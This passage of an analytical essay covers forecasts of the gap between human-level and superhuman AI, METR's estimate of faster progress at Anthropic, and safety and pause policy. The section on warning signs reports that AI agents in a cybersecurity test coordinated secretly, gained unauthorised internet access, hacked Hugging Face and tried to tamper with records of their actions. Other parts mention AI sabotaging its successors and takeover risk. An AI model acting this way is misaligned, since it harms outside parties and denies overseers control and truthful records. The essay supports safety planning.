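The maximum also weakens the dependence between date and takeoff length, because it shortens only long takeoffs, which occur mostly in late runs. It cuts the average takeoff in run 5 from 12 years to about seven and leaves the three earliest runs unchanged. Halstead may well be right about chips, but the runs show how his expected takeoff varies with the date only after the maximum is applied.

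Reweighting also assumes that the forecaster expects a late date for reasons similar to those that make some of the model's runs late. Halstead worried that AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment with its developers' goals might hold back automated coding. In the model, a run is late because its inputs make progress slow. If an alignment problem delayed the automated coder while other abilities kept improving, takeoff after developers solved it might be much faster than in the model's late runs.

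The three August forecasts for the automated coder show how much people who use the same model can disagree:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the source of the estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data.

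Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests.

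METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

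A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose that of every 10 points of past progress, 6 came from better software and 4 from more training compute. To make 20 points in the same time without extra compute, software has to supply 16, which is 2.7 times as many as before. If software progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of each:

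software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to be about 2.7² ≈ 7 times as productive. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12.

If Cotra is right, much of the acceleration happens before human-level AI. Research would then already be moving quickly when human-level AI arrived, which is a reason to expect a short gap between human-level and superhuman AI.

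### Filtering the runs

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. This fits the arithmetic, since 80% of a 0.9-fold increase is about 0.7. Every one of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by that much by November 2026, and even the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that pace until five months later.

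One response was to filter the model, which means keeping only the runs that match the evidence. The next table shows five invented runs.

| Run | AI-caused acceleration, November 2026 | H | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2036 | 2048 | 12 years |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2031 | 2037 | 6 years |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2028 | 2032 | 4 years |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

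The medians across all five runs are 2028 for H, 2032 for S and four years for G. Only runs 4 and 5 have an acceleration of at least 1.7, and in those runs H is 2027 or 2028, S is 2028 or 2029 and G is one year. Keeping only those two runs barely changes the median H but makes the median S more than three years earlier.

Runs 3 and 4 reach human-level AI in the same year, so a forecaster who reweighted by date would treat them identically. Filtering separates them because the evidence is about how strongly AI speeds up research, which affects both the date and the gap. Filtering therefore updates the forecast of the gap without anyone revising it by hand.

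In the group's model, keeping only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because runs that pass only the November test tend to have even faster growth. The group compared this with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
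| Filtered simulation, November figure only | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use Anthropic's own data or staff reports, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. The filtered simulation is the only method in the table that continues past automated research to later milestones, so only it gives pairs of dates.

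All the forecasters in the group now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

Filtering works best when the model is sound and its inputs happened to be unusual. But a result the model gave less than a 4% chance may mean that the model is wrong. The runs that pass the filter would then be the ones whose extreme inputs best offset the mistake, and their gaps could be badly off. Lifland and colleagues looked for such mistakes but reached no firm conclusion.

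A strict filter also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose 4% of runs have an acceleration of about 1.7 and 30% have an acceleration of about 1.3, and METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the true figure is 1.7. The two groups then have relative weights of 4 × 10 = 40 and 30 × 1 = 30. The runs near 1.3 keep 43% of the probability, while a strict filter would give them none.

### Was the acceleration smaller, or not caused by AI?

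dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that another pattern fits it quite well. Anthropic may have gained a large one-off improvement by moving to a bigger family of models, called Mythos, with later progress only 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-caused acceleration would be 1.5. More of the model's runs would pass a filter at that level, and their gaps would probably be longer.

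Tadepalli initially endorsed METR's findings but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that extra computing power for experiments is another likely cause of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about compute concerned training runs, not experiments. In Cotra's formula, experiment compute matters as much as labour. If the company had 2.7 times as much of it as on the old path, labour would need to be only 2.7 times as productive, rather than seven times. A company can't keep buying computing power at an ever-faster rate, so acceleration from this source would be less likely to reinforce itself and would be much weaker evidence about the gap.

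### Research judgement that is hard to check

The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill. Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that splits it into parts by how easily AI can learn each one. In his model, researchers first test ideas in small experiments and then try the best ones at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale improvement that remains at full scale. "Validity" is the extent to which a better score means a better product. It is low, for example, when a change raises a model's test scores without making the model more useful.

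Developers can measure transfer by running the larger experiment, so they can train AI to predict it. Validity is much harder to measure, because it depends on real-world use and AI can learn to game whatever test its developers choose. Bodkin therefore assumes that each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgement of transfer by 3 standard deviations and its judgement of validity by 0.5.

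With these settings, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029. When Bodkin raises the rate for validity to 3 as well, it arrives in June 2027, close to the July 2027 median he attributes to AI Futures Project. Learning this one skill at a sixth of the speed delays its arrival by only 20 months, because gains elsewhere keep compounding.

The evidence doesn't settle which rate is more accurate. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves partly because of tests by P-Zero Research, which also informed Halstead's estimates. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the tests used verifiable tasks, and Bodkin also expects AI to learn judgement on such tasks quickly. He assumes the rate of 0.5 for everything else.

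Bodkin's two dates are for a human-level milestone, so they don't directly show how G changes. But superintelligence also has to be far better than people at judging things that are hard to check. If AI learns this kind of judgment slowly, S should move later by more than H does, so G should grow. More computing power and better skills at easily checked tasks by 2029 would offset some of this.

Tadepalli objects more broadly to using METR's findings as evidence about superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will quickly produce AI that matches experts in every other field, because such AI may need data that only real work in those fields can supply. Faster progress at Anthropic is no evidence against that view. AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research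 ability to general ability very rough, and every simulated date for superintelligence depends on it.

People reacting to METR's report still mostly moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. But Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

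### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible, and Bodkin's dates also assume no deliberate slowdown. AI Futures Project's members are calling for a pause, so they don't regard their assumption as certain to hold.

Readers who want the actual gap have to add their own view of when a slowdown might happen. Suppose every run of a model has a gap of one year. A two-year pause before human-level AI would delay H and S equally and leave the gap at one year, but the same pause between the two milestones would delay only S and make the gap three years. A reader who expects a pause between them with 40% probability would therefore put the chance of a fast takeoff at 60%, even though every run of the model shows one. These forecasts could differ from the Metaculus crowd's, which has no such condition, because of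 different expectations about companies and governments rather than a disagreement about AI.

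## Which safety decisions depend on the gap

Some safety measures are worth taking however quickly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, while others are worth taking only if the gap would be short, or only if it would be long. A forecast that leaves the gap unclear therefore makes only the second kind of measure harder to decide on.

### Comparing the cost with the chance of a fast takeoff

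Suppose a measure costs C. It averts a loss of L if takeoff is fast and achieves nothing if takeoff is slow. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected loss is p × L without the measure and C with it. The measure is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L.

In the four-date example, the two separate date forecasts were consistent with any value of p from 25% to 75%. A measure is worth taking throughout that range if its C/L is below 0.25, and nowhere in that range if its C/L is above 0.75. The decision depends on the joint distribution of the human-level and superhuman dates only when C/L is between 0.25 and 0.75.

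For those ratios, we can calculate the value of learning p. Suppose L is 100, C is 50, and p is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. The average chance of a fast takeoff is then 50%, so a government expects to lose 50 whether it acts or not. If it could learn p first, it would act only at 75%. It would expect to lose 25 if p were 25% and 50 if p were 75%, or 37.5 on average. The information is therefore worth 12.5, an eighth of the loss the measure would avert.

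| Cost of the measure | Best choice without the information | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Act | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | Act | 30 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | Either | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | Don't act | 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 | Don't act | 50 | 50 | 0 |

An eighth of a catastrophe is a lot to gain from a few extra survey questions, provided the answers are reliable.

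Most real measures would still be of some use in a slow takeoff. Suppose a research programme averts a loss of 60 if takeoff is fast and 30 if it is slow. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the programme's expected benefit is 37.5 when p is 25% and 52.5 when p is 75%. Whether to fund it depends on p only if it costs between 37.5 and 52.5, a much narrower range than before.

### Doing alignment research now or leaving it to later AI

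Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The case for doing much of it later is that researchers will then have the actual systems to study and AI to help them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out in 2014 that people working on safety long before human-level AI don't know what form it will take, so their work may be irrelevant. They thought a slow takeoff could make each researcher's work several times as valuable, and that public concern might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work.

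AI could supply even more labour. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer could run AI researchers equivalent to 2 million to 200 million people if expert-level AI cost as much to run as today's systems. Even at the low end, these AI researchers would do about 38,000 years of work in a week.

However, much of that work can't happen in parallel. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If solving alignment took four rounds of training a system, studying it and correcting the method, a gap of less than a year would be too short no matter how many researchers worked on it.

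Nobody knows how long the work would take. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants many years, because he doubts that one or two would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI accelerating the research.

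Leaving the research to AI also requires AI that developers can trust to do it. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could sabotage the development of their successors. However long the gap is, developers would have to align the first human-level AI researchers before relying on their work, so that part of the research has to come before human-level AI.

People working today also have to choose which kind of takeoff to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that safety research generally focus on fast takeoffs, because far fewer people will have worked on the problem by the time it matters. For example, if a slow takeoff leads to 100 times as much safety work as a fast one, and each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount, an extra year of work does 100 times as much good in a fast takeoff. Preparing for a fast takeoff is then the better choice if its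 probability is above about 1%, so the choice is the same anywhere in the range from 25% to 75%.

This depends on how likely success is in each scenario, since extra work achieves nothing if a fast takeoff is hopeless. But if a fast takeoff has a 25% chance of happening, and extra work could help in only one fast takeoff in ten, preparing for one would still do about three times as much good as preparing for a slow one.

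The choice is harder for people with money. Forethought compares the benefit of preventing an AI takeover, meaning AI seizing control from people, if AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027 or 2035. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Two contributors estimated that value on a scale from 0 (AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future):

| Full automation of AI R&D by the end of | First contributor | Second contributor |
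|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by one estimate and 54% more by another, mainly because a handful of people are less likely to end up with nearly all the power. Someone who could reduce the takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case, but only one in the 2035 case, would still do more good by preparing for 2027, unless she thought the 2035 case was at least 1.6 times as likely (using the 29% estimate) or 1.3 times as likely (using the 54% estimate).

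Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately are probably in this position, but funders probably aren't. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. If takeoff is slow, they may also have time to pay for large amounts of human-level AI research. Saving money for that purpose is a bet on a long gap. Forethought says its numbers could easily have come out differently on another day, so the method is more useful than the result.

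People might also hand problems other than alignment to later AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise the view that aligned superintelligence would solve everything else. They list new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, claims to resources in space and the rights of digital beings among the problems people can't always delegate. Some of these could become urgent before superintelligence exists to consult, so even a short gap wouldn't justify ignoring them.

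### Relying on warning signs

Waiting for a warning works only if people can finish responding before superhuman AI arrives. If a response takes R months and the warning comes W months before human-level AI, the gap has to be longer than R − W months. For example, if a response takes 18 months, the gap has to be longer than six months when the warning comes a year before human-level AI, and longer than 21 months when it comes three months after.

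In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave developers a warning of this kind. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But at the end of November, Amodei was still proposing what he called an early outline of a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). R is therefore much shorter for a company that can stop its own work than for a government that needs a new law.

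The deadline may also come before superhuman AI. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Someone who shares this worry can't wait for human-level AI and rely on the gap to give them time to respond.

Another kind of warning is a rise in the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their AI is improving. Their own calculation of how progress might accelerate shows why the alarm level matters. It begins when AI fully automates AI R&D. Software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The time until progress is m times as fast as at the start is then

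4.5 × (1 − 1/m) / (1 − 0.76) months.

This gives about 17 months for a tenfold acceleration. The next table shows how much of that time remains when an alarm goes off.

| Pace that sets off the alarm | Time left until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the starting pace | 10.6 months |
| 2 times | 7.5 months |
| 3 times | 4.4 months |
| 5 times | 1.9 months |

If the response takes six months, an alarm set at twice the starting pace leaves enough time, but waiting until three times the starting pace is too late. With a low threshold, though, a one-off improvement could set off a false alarm.

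The calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. Progress speeds up only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% intervals include values below 1. AI progress could therefore slow down instead after full automation, in which case an alarm would leave much more time to respond.

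Reporting requirements would give people outside the companies this evidence sooner, which increases W. They would be useful even to someone with no idea how long the gap will be.

### Preparing rules before or after human-level AI

Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. By their reasoning, rules that a government starts writing after human-level AI arrives would be ready before superhuman AI only if the gap between the two lasted several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument also supports preparing early, because they think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

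The opposing argument is that regulators usually respond to technology they can see. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that the best time to regulate is after very powerful systems are in use but before AGI, though its writers don't fully accept the case they present. Rules written earlier may also do harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drafted law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

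Waiting doesn't guarantee better drafting, though. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try slowing AI at some point, whether or not anyone has prepared. He argues that if nobody works out the details now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

Governments can avoid part of this dispute by writing rules now and deciding later whether to enforce them. Suppose the rules from the earlier example cost 5 to write and 45 to enforce. The government will learn whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 25% or 75%, but by then it will be too late to start writing the rules.

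| | If the chance turns out to be 25% | If the chance turns out to be 75% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules written | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Rules written, enforced only at 75% | 5 + 25 = 30 | 5 + 45 = 50 | 40 |

Writing the rules reduces the expected loss from 50 to 40, even though the government may never enforce them. It would be worth paying up to 15 to write them. If the rules are prepared in advance, the gap can also be much shorter, because it only has to allow time to activate them.

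*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories say the world may need the option to gain time but doesn't yet have the means to do so. People who disagree about takeoff speed can support this request, because having the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them.

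### Pausing between the milestones

A pause between human-level and superhuman AI would give people time they might not otherwise have. Cotra thinks slowing down is clearly worthwhile if it gives people a year or two to absorb 2100-level technology before they have to deal with 2200-level technology. Someone who expects automated science to move at roughly today's pace would expect little benefit from the extra time.

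AI Futures Project's case for an immediate industry-wide pause follows from its 2027 forecast for the superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems, and that people would be in an extremely bad position if misaligned systems built their own successors. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, one of Chan's co-authors, doesn't go as far, but Axios quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

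Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so stopping would lead to a lot of illness and death that AI could have prevented.

The length of the gap affects when governments would need to start negotiating a pause. If they took a year to negotiate and verify an agreement, and superhuman AI arrived six months after human-level AI, they would have to start at least six months before human-level AI to finish in time. Lifland therefore wants to stop AI research first, partly to buy time, and then negotiate with China. He thinks a lasting slowdown needs an international agreement because the US lead is far shorter than the many years he considers necessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford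 to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

A pause may also add much less time than it lasts. People at AI Futures Project have estimated the effects of several proposals, and the table includes figures from Lifland and from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A "waiting period" is the time before a company may use a new model to help build later ones.

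| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run (the first main stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for the superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months for the superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
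| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

The 60- to 90-day waiting period delays the later milestone more than the earlier one, lengthening the time between them by perhaps one and a half to three months. This is a rough estimate because it subtracts median delays. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that limits on computing power slow progress immediately, while waiting periods have more effect in the longer term. Ideally, they would combine the two. But Larsen and Dean think even a year's delay would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

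A pause before human-level AI could shorten the gap by letting unused computing power accumulate. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later. That would be beneficial unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. If so, the pause would do more harm than good.

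The value of the earlier months depends on what researchers can do with them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because using the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models offer plenty of valuable evidence. If he is right, a month now may be worth nearly as much as a month during takeoff, and the case for waiting is weaker than it was.

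### If superhuman AI changes the world slowly

Someone can expect a short gap and still oppose expensive preparations because she expects superhuman AI to take a long time to affect the world. Cotra describes people who think AGI will merely sustain economic growth of about 2% a year in the richest countries, or add half a percentage point to it. Chan and colleagues want urgent preparations, but they say effects might be slow because scientific experiments take time, new technologies need supply chains for specialised materials, and developers have to comply with regulations. AI could also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in general.

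On this view, researchers would have years to study superhuman systems before those systems could do great harm. Warning signs would accumulate, regulators could respond to real problems, and a pause would mostly delay benefits. In the cost test, people who hold this view can agree that a fast takeoff has a 75% chance of happening. They dispute the size of L, the loss that early action would avert, so a better forecast of the gap wouldn't change their minds.

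Slow effects protect more against dangers that require new industries, such as an army of robots, than against cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Amodei's botnet would spread through computers that already exist. In biology, Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. Slow supply chains would then hold back the defence more than the attack.

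### Decisions that need a different probability

The right probability for the test depends on the decision, and it isn't always the overall chance of a fast takeoff. Someone deciding whether to fund an emergency programme that must be ready by 2030 needs the chance that both human-level AI arrives by 2030 and superhuman AI follows within two years. A government that has seen human-level AI arrive in 2028 needs the chance of a fast takeoff given that date. The table shows these probabilities for the two pairings in the four-date example.

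| Probability | Dates paired in order | Equal dates paired |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 25% | 75% |
| Human-level AI by 2030 and a fast takeoff | 25% | 25% |
| Fast takeoff, if human-level AI arrives in 2028 | 100% | 0% |
| Fast takeoff, if human-level AI arrives in 2030 | 0% | 100% |
| Superhuman AI by 2034 | 50% | 50% |

The overall chance of a fast takeoff triples from one pairing to the other, but the funder's probability stays at 25%. Superhuman AI in 2030 can only follow human-level AI in 2028 or 2030, so it always means an early, fast takeoff. The next possible date for superhuman AI is 2034, more than two years after either human-level date. The funder can therefore decide from the two date forecasts alone, as can anyone who only needs to know how likely superhuman AI is by a given year.

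The government in 2028, by contrast, knows even less than the overall range of 25% to 75% suggests, because one pairing implies that a fast takeoff is certain and the other implies that a slow one is. A safety plan with a fixed deadline may therefore require no information about dependence, while a plan that takes effect when human-level AI arrives may require a great deal.

Real forecasts overlap more than these four dates do, and the funder's probability would rarely be the same for every pairing. But that probability cannot exceed the chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2032, which limits how much the dependence can affect it.

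### Which conclusions survive the whole range

The table sorts the main recommendations by whether they hold whenever the probability of a fast takeoff is between 25% and 75%. It assumes that losses from a fast takeoff would be large, which people who expect slow effects would dispute.

| Recommendation | Holds throughout the range? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Align the first AI researchers before relying on their work | Yes | Developers need this before the gap begins |
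| Aim today's technical safety research mainly at fast takeoffs | Yes, if extra work has diminishing returns | The break-even chance is about 1% in the example above |
| Require companies to report how far AI has automated their research | Yes, if the cost is below a quarter of the loss it averts | It gives earlier warning in both cases |
| Write emergency rules and test ways to verify them | Yes, if writing them is cheap | Governments can decide later whether to enforce them |
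| Save money to pay for AI safety researchers later | No | It needs a long gap and trustworthy AI |
| Wait for human-level AI before writing rules | No | It fails if the gap is shorter than the time to write them |
| Accept a pause that costs half as much as the loss it would avert | No | It is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50% |

The recommendations that make sense whether the gap is short or long mostly take few resources or can be reversed, while the others commit people to one view of the gap. Mowshowitz applies a similar standard to timing. He thinks a good plan has to cope with superintelligence in 2027 but also needs a fallback if progress takes longer. That standard rules out using all of one's resources to prepare for 2027 or saving them all for a slow takeoff.

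The range of 25% to 75% is only an example. At a 5% chance of a fast takeoff, a reporting requirement whose burden is 1% of the loss it averts would still be worthwhile, but a pause whose burden is 10% of the loss it averts would not.

### The gap is partly a choice

The test so far treats the chance of a fast takeoff as fixed, but a pause or a waiting period is meant to change it. If a measure costs C and lowers the chance from p₀ to p₁, it is worth taking when

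p₀ − p₁ > C / L.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw a related distinction. They think technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because that is where early work matters most. People choosing an overall strategy shouldn't assume one, since their choices affect how likely it is. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control, but also less able to improve itself quickly. These invented figures show how it could be worse in both kinds of takeoff and still be the safer choice:

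| Design | Chance of a fast takeoff | Chance of disaster if fast | Chance of disaster if slow | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Neuromorphic | 20% | 80% | 15% | 28% |

Anyone who uses a forecast to choose a policy also needs to know which policy the forecaster assumed. Suppose forecasters give an 80% chance of a fast takeoff without a pause, a 20% chance with one, and a 70% chance that governments will pause. Their overall chance of a fast takeoff is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. If a pause does half as much harm as a fast takeoff, it is justified when it lowers the chance of one by more than 50 percentage points. Here it lowers the chance by 60, so a government should pause. But a government that saw only the overall forecast might decide against pausing because 38% is below 50%, when the forecast is that low only because the forecasters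 expect a pause.

Some forecasters state whether they assume a deliberate slowdown. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence assuming that people don't choose to go slower, though he adds that they should. AI Futures Project has published dates with and without a slowdown. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

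With human-level AI forecast for 2029, superhuman AI dates of 2030 and 2040 would give gaps of one year and eleven years for the same technology. Forecasters could prevent that confusion by giving the gap twice, once assuming no deliberate slowdown and once under a named policy such as a 90-day waiting period.
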